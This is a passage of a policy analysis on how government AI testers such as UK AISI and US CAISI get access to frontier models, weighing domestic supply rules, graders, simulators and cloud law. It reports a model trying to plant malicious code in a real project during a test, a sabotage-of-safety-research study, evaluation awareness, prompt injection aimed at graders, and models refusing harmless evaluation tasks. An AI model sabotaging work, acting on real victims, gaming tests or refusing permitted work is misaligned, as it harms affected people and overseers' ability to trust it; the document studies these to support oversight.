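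Details of one American tester's access are public. METR (2026) had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 through an API (a connection that lets software send prompts to the model), and could see the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. But METR is a private non-profit, and it assessed whether the model could speed up AI research. Its work is no substitute for AISI's cyber tests, particularly as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model the company had released.

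On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. It also quotes a senior American official, who said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

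That last claim is hard to square with what AISI had been testing.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI test it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Reportedly not |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |

The official may have meant that American agencies always go first, which would leave time for AISI if the agencies finish early enough. Perhaps they finished in time for GPT-6 Astra but not for the later models. The White House may also have applied its policy unevenly, or adopted it later than the official implied.

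Anthropic may have had its own reason to withhold Mythos 5.1, but the evidence points more towards the US government's influence. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the government to expand access to domestic and international partners, and Politico reported that the company appeared to have gone along with the White House so far. Still, Anthropic might well have hesitated to send AISI another model when one had just tried to plant malicious code in a real software project from inside an AISI test. According to Ticong, it paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incident and tightened containment and monitoring. If this concern was the reason, AISI could address it on any cloud by blocking internet access and monitoring its agents live.

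AISI mainly lost time to test these models before launch. Its staff could test Opus 5.5 as paying customers once it was on sale, but only with the safeguards on and too late to affect the release. They couldn't buy Mythos 5.1. They could presumably use Fable 5.1, but its safeguards block much of the cyber and biology work that AISI would want to examine. In April, an early version of Mythos became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI would surely have wanted to run that test on the new version before launch.

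It is hard to say which findings AISI missed. The British government doesn't publish a running list of the models AISI tests, according to a minister's reply in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI had found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 before its release, so it could have missed a substantial number in the September models. But those models may have had fewer weaknesses, or other testers may have found the ones AISI missed.

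The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision, and *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called this a big win for Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the first report of the request to the reversal. The reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. Reuters' account, carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), describes what developers may now do voluntarily, but doesn't say that they must give AISI anything or that AISI has received Mythos 5.1.

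Observers disagreed in September about whether Mythos 5.1 was a one-off. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* proposed waiting for the next launch, because a second omission, with OpenAI joining in, would mean that AISI was losing the access its work depends on. Both happened within a fortnight. The reversal suggests that the damage can be repaired, but also that AISI's access depends on White House decisions that can change within a month.

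### Agreements, orders and the power to demand a model

AISI can't compel a developer to share a model, but developers can give it extensive access under voluntary agreements while relations are good. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave both bodies several early versions of its safety classifiers, including before it deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic could stop providing this access at any time without breaking British law.

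In the June debate, one peer said that AISI had found ways around the guardrails of both new models before launch and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models but didn't comment on the alleged findings. The minister also defended the existing system, in which regulators oversee AI in their own sectors.

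CAISI's agreements are voluntary too, but it has a much stronger government behind it. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement for the US government to see certain new models before anyone else. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that the threshold for including a model is classified. It also observes that the June directive showed companies that the government can command what they don't volunteer. Four weeks after the order, Anthropic promised designated US government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with technical staff to work beside the evaluators. It also promised a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, so CAISI will get some of its computing from the developer whose models it is testing.

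The White House influenced more than evaluators' access. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

Procurement probably has some effect on whether developers give governments access to their models. RUSI argues that being a trusted partner of the US government can give a developer an advantage in procurement, and so a commercial reason to let government testers in. RUSI bases this on incentives and doesn't identify a developer that traded access for a contract. The US government's restrictions on Anthropic as a supplier further complicate the argument. If the argument is right, though, a rule that directs public money to domestic firms would weaken a government's influence over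 foreign developers. Britain and the EU could still use the size of their markets, but they would be competing with the US government, which is also a customer and controls export licences.

The EU is the only one of the three with a published legal power to demand access. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission require documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers apply whether or not the AI Office is a customer, and regardless of whose cloud it uses.

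It isn't clear whether the AI Office has yet used Article 92 to make an unwilling developer give it access to a model. Requests for information need not be public, so a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that it hasn't. In the one well-documented case of European access in this period, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of negotiation, and it still didn't have Mythos 5.1. But ENISA can't use the AI Office's powers, so its experience is weak evidence of how a formal demand would go.

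Those powers might not reach every important model. The Act regulates models on the EU market, and Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. The AI Office could argue that Anthropic's system card describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, and that Fable 5.1 is generally available. That seems reasonable, but Anthropic might still contest a demand for Mythos 5.1, the less restricted configuration.

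A legal power to demand access would have been of little use against the June directive. If the Commission had demanded access to Fable 5 that week, Anthropic would have had to disobey either the Commission or the US government. The Commission's strongest threat is to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and the American order had already removed Fable 5 from that market. A statutory power is much better suited to a developer that prefers not to cooperate.

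Legal power may also make developers warier in ordinary times. RUSI reports that they are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator and could fine them for what it finds. AISI's lack of legal power may be part of the reason Anthropic shared so much with it before September.

### Whether a secure facility would earn deeper access

Access ranges from the public interface to a copy of the weights. The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues examines the risks at each level. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, and its ratings are indicative judgements, not measured frequencies. The middle columns of the table below follow the report's scheme, and the last column is an inference about what a secure domestic facility would change.

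| Level of access | What it adds | Main security worries | What a domestic facility could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, public interface | Final answers and patterns of refusal | Users finding ways around safeguards, or copying the model's behaviour through mass queries | Almost nothing |
| Partial view of internals | Word probabilities, raw reasoning, limited fine-tuning | Tampering with safeguards, leaked design information | A little, by protecting logs and credentials |
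| Full view of internals, in place | Weights and internal activity that testers can read but not remove | Theft, accidental leaks | Possibly a lot, if the developer trusts it |
| Copy of the weights | Freedom to run and alter the model without the developer | Permanent loss of control | Necessary, but nowhere near sufficient |

AISI's pre-release access is hard to place in a single row because a model version without safeguards is much more sensitive than the public product, even if testers only send it prompts.

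Developers have good reason to worry about the kinds of access in the lower rows. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted the full weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues say that letting someone read a model's internals carries a high risk of both theft and accidental exposure. They consider letting someone change the internals riskiest, because an attacker could insert a hidden weakness that affects every later user.

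Their remedies for theft include screening evaluators' staff and using secure enclaves like the one The Future Society describes. A government could help with both, since it already vets people for secret work and runs restricted buildings. A developer that refuses deep access because it fears a leak might allow it in such a building. Domestic infrastructure could plausibly improve an evaluation in this way.

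But Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control on their list, including the enclave. They don't discuss a foreign government building an enclave and asking for the weights. From Anthropic's point of view, that arrangement would add a risk, because even a friendly government would control the building where the model runs. State-sponsored groups are among the main suspects in model theft, and Hurel and colleagues judge access to the machines a model runs on to be the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

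Whoever can switch the enclave off has a large advantage. If Anthropic holds the keys, it can put its weights in a British facility with some confidence, but it can also shut the facility down when the US government tells it to. If AISI holds the keys, tests could physically continue during a cut-off, but Anthropic would have far less reason to send the weights. Sending them abroad could also require permission from the US government, which would be at least as concerned about exporting the weights as about letting foreigners use the model through an interface.

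A secure facility might therefore lead to deeper access when the obstacle is fear of theft, but it would help very little when the obstacle is an order from the developer's own government. Neither reason American officials reportedly gave in 2026 concerned the quality of AISI's buildings or computers. The July incident is the only sign that AISI's own security may have mattered.

### What the cut-offs show about dependence

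Many people in Britain took the June directive as a warning about depending on American AI. In the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, Robert Trager called AI "a core national capability" and treated reliable access as a matter for Parliament. In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, predicted that such restrictions would happen again and proposed that the institute lead the training of a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". RUSI mentions that a separate industry coalition, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

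They are right about the danger of relying on foreign models. According to one peer, Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, too little time for any foreign customer to arrange a replacement. If a hospital had been relying on Fable 5, a British model could have kept the hospital's service running, though perhaps less well.

An evaluator can't replace the model it is testing, and a British supercomputer would have had no weights to run. Domestic computing would have protected AISI's other work: stored results, tests of open-weight models it had already downloaded, and graders running on its own machines. The June directive would have done limited damage to that work anyway, because Anthropic's older models stayed available and an evaluator using Fable 5 as a grader could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8.

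Most remedies that would address access directly are diplomatic or legal. Researchers at the University of Surrey, responding to the June events, advise countries to negotiate access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee could have exempted AISI's staff from a ban on foreign nationals, which neither Anthropic nor a British purchasing rule could do, but it would work only as long as the US government honoured it. A British law requiring tests before launch, which some critics called for after Mythos 5.1, would help if a developer chose to withhold access, but a developer under American orders might not launch in Britain.

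The British government's theory is that the country needs technologies "that no one else can do without". It has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new kinds of chips. Domestic purchasing might eventually affect access, but only through this route. Public orders would help a British chip company grow, American developers would come to need its products, and Britain would ask for testing rights in return. This resembles Merchant's managed dependence, with chips as the bargaining tool. But each step could fail, and the process would take years, so an order for British chips in 2026 would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 that September.

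## Whether domestic or approved models and software suffice as tools

An evaluator can probably do most of its grading and coding with a model several months behind the best. It needs a model closer to the best to attack the model under test, or to create tests which that model will treat as real use. A preference for domestic models does little harm to American evaluators, because American models lead. An origin requirement would do more harm to a European or British evaluator, since it would rule out both the American models and the Chinese open-weight models that are the obvious substitute.

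### One study with one main supplier

Evaluators use language models to write test tasks, play the people and systems that the AI being tested deals with, grade what it did, and help engineers write code. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on one American company's models for this kind of work. It tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used them as research assistants.

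In each test, Sonnet 4.5 acted out a written scenario. It wrote the target model's instructions, played the human user, and made up a result whenever the target called a tool. If the target refused or wrote that this looked like a test, Sonnet 4.5 could rewind the conversation and try something else. A language model graded the transcripts using notes on what sabotage would look like in each scenario, and people checked some of the transcripts it flagged.

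The researchers chose Sonnet 4.5 because it did best in informal early trials. They built on Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, and added an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They used records of AISI staff working with Claude Code to learn what real use looks like.

If Britain had an origin requirement that exempted only the models being tested, AISI could still have tested the study's four models, but it could not have used the same simulator or coding assistant. It would have needed a British model to play the role of Anthropic's staff.

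### What a weaker simulator does to a result

A simulator has to be realistic, because a model may behave better if it treats the situation as a test. The simulator in the standard version of Petri sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or returned results that looked fake. AISI's additions made it more realistic, and Sonnet 4.5 picked AISI's transcripts as less test-like in 74% of comparisons with the standard version. On everyday coding tasks, even the best model could tell AISI's simulation from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to tell from real use.

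Both versions used the same model as the simulator, so the improvement came from software and instructions that AISI could keep if it changed models. A weaker model in a good setup might well outperform a stronger one in a poor setup, though Souly and colleagues published no comparison of simulators.

A simulator can also change the test itself. The researchers had told Sonnet 4.5 to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes turned a harmless task into a suspicious one. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about doing pupils' homework for them, which the targets sometimes refused. Someone who looked only at the refusal rate would have attributed those refusals to the targets rather than to the simulator's change.

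Sonnet 4.5 was both the simulator and one of the targets, so in some runs it was testing itself. That isn't necessarily a problem, but an evaluator would want to repeat the test with a different company's model as the simulator, which it couldn't do if its government had approved only one company's models.

Evaluators will probably need good simulators more often after the July incident, in which UK AISI's agents acted against real people, because testing agents on simulated victims is much safer than giving them internet access. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) describes a fully simulated evaluation built to find out whether other models would behave as Mythos 5 had.

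### How a grading error changes a measured rate

In the sabotage study, the grader flagged a small share of the transcripts. People read a subset of those and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the target had given a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. If AISI had published the grader's figure, it would have reported sabotage that its staff could not confirm.

The size of such an error depends on how common the behaviour is. If a grader catches a share *c* of real cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of innocent ones, and the true rate is *p*, then:

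measured rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The table applies this to 1,000 transcripts and two invented graders.

| | Strong grader | Weak grader |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases caught | 90% | 80% |
| Innocent transcripts flagged | 1% | 5% |
| Measured rate if 10 transcripts (1%) are sabotage | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| Share of those flags that are real | 48% | 14% |
| Measured rate if 500 transcripts (50%) are sabotage | 45.5% | 42.5% |

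For a common behaviour, the weak grader's result is only 3 points lower than the strong grader's. But many of the behaviours that worry alignment researchers are rare, and for a rare behaviour the weak grader's result is nearly six times the true rate. Almost all of the excess comes from transcripts that don't contain the behaviour.

An evaluator that knows *c* and *f* can correct the measured rate, but the correction is unreliable when the behaviour is rare. If the weak grader's false-alarm rate is known only to be between 4% and 6%, the corrected estimate ranges from zero to about 2.3%, and the evaluator cannot tell a minister whether there is a problem.

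Having people read everything the grader flags is safer. With the weak grader, they would read about 58 transcripts per thousand instead of 19, and they would still miss two of the ten real cases instead of one. So a mediocre domestic grader mostly adds to staff workload, which would be a greater burden for a small institute than for AISI.

### Tools that refuse the work

The most capable model can also be an awkward tool for evaluators, because much of their work looks like misuse. Souly and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help with AISI's research. One task was only to format text describing the test scenarios. In the other case, Claude Code cooperated after a researcher wrote a list of answers explaining why the research mattered, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even with that explanation.

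The CDC, America's public-health agency, had a similar problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A government's approved list may therefore include a model that is secure and very capable but useless for questions about pathogens.

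An evaluator that hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals without anyone's permission. This may make a weaker model more useful for drafting dangerous test questions than a stronger one that refuses.

### How CAISI tests Chinese models

CAISI has assessed a series of Chinese models since 2025, and its reports give the best public measure of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, but downloads the Chinese models' weights and runs them on its own cloud servers. It therefore sends nothing, including its prompts, to the Chinese developers or to other companies that host their models.

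The method requires some care. CAISI ran a compressed version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 because the developer, Z.ai, seems to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that nothing had gone wrong. On mathematics, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower and would have understated the model's ability.

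CAISI's first assessment, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. Two months later, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1.

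In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier. It bases such estimates on a single ability score for each model, calculated from benchmark results much as a student's ability is estimated from exam answers. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and every additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. On a typical task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 7% of the time.

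DeepSeek's own benchmarks had suggested a lag of only two months. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 did noticeably worse on the tests that developers had not been able to see or train on. Evaluators should be equally wary of a supplier's scores when choosing a grader.

GLM-5.2 followed in June. CAISI found the model's overall ability similar to that of an American model released six months earlier, and its cyber ability similar to that of one released four months earlier.

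*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released on 16 July, reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, three months after the first closed model did so. But on a benchmark of 41 real software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the leading models did so about 20 times.

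The two bodies published these results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due to be released. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and they don't say who hosted it. So an "open" model can be as hard to access as a closed one in its first days, and a rule against sending prompts to foreign servers could delay testing.

### What an origin requirement would cost

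A model that lags by months is not necessarily a worse tool. The table shows some of CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and for the best of three American models: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | What it involves | GLM-5.2 | Best American model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
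| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| ExploitBench | Turning software flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |

Marking a short answer against an expert's rubric is more like the tasks in the first two rows than those in the last two, so GLM-5.2 would probably be a good enough grader for most tests. It would be a poor choice for writing the hardest cyber tasks or checking that they are solvable. The true gaps may be somewhat wider than those in the table, because CAISI caps the computing each model may use, and AISI has found that newer closed models gain the most from additional computing.

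Vulnerability to manipulation and political bias can also make a model unsuitable for grading particular tests. The system being tested could include instructions in its answers to manipulate the grader. NIST found in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to obey such malicious instructions. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack that CAISI tried, but was less resistant than American closed models to attacks tailored to it. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking went along with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so it could reasonably grade an English hacking test but not Chinese answers about Taiwan.

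These figures all date from July or earlier, and newer open-weight models may have narrowed the gap since. They also cover only American and Chinese models, so they don't show how a European, British or Indian model would perform. France has Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, and India has chosen the company Sarvam to build a national model. If Merchant is right that only the United States and China build frontier models, those companies' models lag further behind than the Chinese ones do, though it's hard to say by how much.

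Britain is an unusual case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A lenient official might count Gemini as British-made. It would then meet an origin requirement but still fail a control requirement.

An evaluator could test at little expense whether a domestic model is a good enough grader for its own purposes. AISI already compares automatic graders with human scores, and could run a domestic model on 400 old transcripts that people had found innocent. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 4 flags and a rate of 5% about 20, which is enough to tell a strong grader from a weak one. If the domestic model did well, requiring graders to be domestic would have almost no drawback.

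### America's ban on Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The order did not distinguish between testing a model and using it for office work, so read literally it covered CAISI, which is part of the Department of Commerce.

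The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. The orders differ considerably in whom they bind.

| Order | Who had to follow it | Status in late 2026 | Effect on CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's directive | All federal agencies | A judge blocked it in March and found it unlawful in August | Covered CAISI on its face for about five weeks |
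| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, with a ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | The Pentagon and its contractors | The same judge blocked it, then found it unlawful | None directly |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The Pentagon and contractors working for it | An appeals court upheld it in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing | None directly |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that various Commerce offices removed Anthropic's products in early March. FedScoop lists one of these offices, the International Trade Administration, among the agencies that had stopped or planned to stop using the company's tools. It isn't clear whether CAISI also removed them, or whether its engineers lost Claude as a coding assistant.

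The court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) of 26 March barred agencies from applying the directive and took effect a week later. By mid-April CAISI was actively testing Mythos's hacking ability, according to a Politico story that Reuters cited but could not confirm in *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026). CAISI's July report removes most of the doubt. It includes scores for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, both newer than the ban, and CAISI tested them with some safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's help.

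If the ban interrupted CAISI's testing, it probably did so only for weeks. CAISI seems to have had an easier time than agencies that wanted to use the same model. In late April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) describes senior technology officials still waiting for guidance in June.

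The clearest loss was at the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try models before adopting them. GSA calls it an "evaluation suite", and NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluation for it. GSA removed all of Anthropic's models from USAi on the day of the order, so agencies could no longer compare Claude with its rivals there. Such comparisons are a kind of testing, though not for dangerous abilities. The National Nuclear Security Administration also told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models, which would have included any tests of them.

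The September appeals ruling has little effect on CAISI. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case. Meanwhile, the designation could affect a testing company that works for both CAISI and the Pentagon. After an earlier ruling in the same case, MeriTalk reported that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. Such a company would have to keep its tools for Pentagon work separate from its tools for CAISI work.

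Here the evaluator's own government banned an American supplier that had passed its security reviews, whereas supporters of domestic supply usually worry that a foreign government will cut an evaluator off. An evaluator can guard against losing an instrument by having a second supplier ready. One of Anthropic's partners kept serving a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration by switching from Claude to a competitor's model. CAISI could switch graders in the same way, but it could not substitute another model for one it was testing.

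### Proposals to bar Chinese models

Congress has considered several bans on Chinese AI in government, with exceptions for some research. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would stop agencies from buying or using AI from China and other adversary countries. As introduced, it allowed exceptions for research and other purposes. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, from February 2025, would remove DeepSeek's app from official devices, with exceptions for national-security work and security researchers.

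CAISI's tests would easily fit within either set of exceptions. It would also be strange for the government to forbid them, because the president's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. But if an official has to approve each exception, CAISI could lose days just when a new model comes out. An exception written for agencies may also not cover the companies they hire, and the GSA's draft contract clause, which would limit contractors to American AI, has no exception for evaluation.

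A ban on using Chinese models as tools would hardly affect CAISI, which has better American ones. It would affect a country much more if that country copied the American rule but had no comparable models of its own.

### Inspect as a shared tool

When AISI released Inspect in May 2024, the UK government listed other governments among its intended users. AISI says some have since adopted it but doesn't name them. CAISI's reports show that CAISI is one of the adopters. It runs its agent tests with an agent that comes with Inspect, rebuilt ExploitBench to run on Inspect, and took its version of FrontierScience from Inspect Evals, a shared collection of more than 200 tests. CAISI therefore does much of its testing with free British software, though it has to give preference to American AI.

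Shared software makes it easier for evaluators to work under a purchasing rule. Because Inspect works with many suppliers' models, an evaluator that loses access to its grader model can switch to another without rewriting the test. Shared software also saves small institutes a lot of work. AISI reports that Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own software, because it would have needed months to build some of the same features. If a rule stops one government from running a particular model, an ally can run the same test and send back the results, provided both are willing to share the questions.

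A strict origin requirement for software could still exclude Inspect outside Britain, although its origin would be hard to determine because more than 240 people from around the world have contributed to it. Any government can read the code and keep its own copy, which a foreign supplier can't later withdraw, so most of the usual reasons for wanting domestic software don't apply.

But using the same software doesn't guarantee the same results. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in its joint report with AISI two weeks later. The joint report doesn't explain the difference. CAISI also says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and token budgets. Two governments that want to rely on each other's tests would have to agree on those settings too.

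## Whether domestic supply makes evaluation more secure and independent

A control requirement can make an evaluator's data and machines somewhat safer, because the US government would find it hard to search or shut down a cloud supplier with no American owner or business. A location requirement does very little against the same risks. Neither requirement prevents the developer of a closed model from reading the test prompts, or corrects the mistakes an evaluator makes when it sets up its own cloud, and AISI made serious mistakes in setting up its cloud.

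### What an evaluator has to keep secret

An evaluator holds developers' secrets as well as its own. According to CEPA, AISI was the only non-American body that could judge the safety of Claude Mythos when Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release. Google DeepMind (2025) has agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI. Testers of a closed model rarely hold its weights, but their logs record what an unreleased model can do and which tricks defeat its safeguards. Anyone who stole the logs could immediately use the tricks that the developer hadn't yet blocked.

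The evaluator's own material includes prompts about biological weapons and cyberattack methods. Some of it may draw on classified knowledge, in which case a foreign intelligence service could infer the government's concerns from the choice of questions alone. Harmless questions must also be kept secret, because a model that has trained on a question will score too well on it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had trained on test questions.

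### How American law reaches data stored abroad

In 2016, an appeals court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to comply with an American warrant, issued in a drugs case, for emails stored on a server in Ireland. The US Congress settled the matter in the investigators' favour in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act. The Act's main provision, in the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. American investigators can therefore obtain a warrant for data on an American company's servers in London or Frankfurt.

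The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) stresses that investigators who want the content of an account must first persuade a judge that it probably contains evidence of a specific crime. It also lists Britain, France and Australia among the many countries that claim a similar power over data abroad. An evaluator's logs would rarely be evidence of a crime, but an American prosecutor might have wanted the records of AISI's July incident if any of the people or organisations affected were American.

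Disclosures seem very rare. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* says that since 2020 the company has given the US government no content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* says that disclosures of foreign businesses' content amount to 0.008% of the demands the company receives. Both companies want to keep selling to foreign governments, so they have a strong incentive to present the law as harmless.

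To learn what a foreign evaluator had found, the US government would be more likely to use its intelligence powers than a criminal warrant. A legal opinion that scholars at the Universität zu Köln wrote for Germany's interior ministry covers both. The last column of this table is an inference from that opinion.

| American power | Who approves its use | Does the provider have to help? | What a domestic owner would change |
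|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act, as amended by the CLOUD Act | Normally a judge, case by case | Yes | A lot, if the supplier has no American business |
| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | A secret court, once a year, for whole categories of information | Yes | A lot, if the servers are also outside the United States |
| Executive Order 12333 | The conditions are not public | No, agencies can exploit security flaws | Nothing directly |

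Section 702 applies to non-Americans outside the United States, which includes most of AISI's staff. AWS gives its figure of zero in a discussion mostly about criminal warrants, so it isn't clear how far the figure applies to intelligence orders.

An American cloud company can't escape these powers just by setting up a European subsidiary. The Cologne opinion explains that American courts interpret "control" broadly. They can order a parent company to get the data from its subsidiary, and fine the parent if it doesn't comply.

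European ownership doesn't always keep a supplier's data out of reach of American orders either. Inside Privacy (2019) points out that investigators can serve an order on a European provider's American subsidiary for any customer data the subsidiary controls. According to the Cologne scholars, a branch in the United States would probably bring the European company itself under American courts. Selling to American customers may be enough if the case concerns those sales. A supplier could avoid this by staying out of the American market or by keeping its American business separate, as CADA's level 2 would require.

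Public evaluators may have better legal protection than ordinary customers. AWS argues that foreign governments may be able to claim sovereign immunity for their data. A government can also sign a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States and ask for limits on orders that target its residents. But the U.S. Department of Justice notes that both sides can still use their ordinary legal powers outside such an agreement.

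### What encryption can and cannot protect

Encryption works best for stored data. If AISI alone holds the keys to its archived prompts and transcripts, Amazon can hand over only scrambled text. AWS says the CLOUD Act gives the authorities no new power to make a provider decrypt anything. The Cologne opinion mostly supports this, and says a provider that can't read the data probably wouldn't have to disclose it. But American courts expect companies to preserve evidence and might punish a provider for cutting off its own access to data, which gives providers a reason not to cut it off completely.

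A running sandbox or grader is harder to protect than stored data because a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it. AWS addresses this with Nitro, a system of special hardware and software meant to stop even Amazon's operators from seeing what a customer is running. The security firm NCC Group has validated Nitro's design.

A hardware enclave goes further by encrypting everything in memory with a key that the chip creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. The customer can also check the enclave's software through attestation before sending any data. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%.

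Enclaves still require some trust. Trask and colleagues explain that the cloud company and the chip maker could defeat the protection by working together, but that neither could easily do so alone. This is more reassuring to an evaluator worried about a dishonest cloud company than to one worried about the US government, which could in principle pressure both companies if both are American. Washington would find it harder to enlist a European company running the same American chips. This is probably the best technical argument for a control requirement, although it depends on a kind of pressure that may never have been applied.

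### Keeping prompts from the developer

None of this hides the prompts from the developer of a closed model. *Position* (2025) calls for mutual privacy in outside evaluations and argues that current methods particularly neglect the evaluator's privacy. The no-logging guarantees that AISI suggested in 2024 would help, but the evaluator would have to trust that they were being followed.

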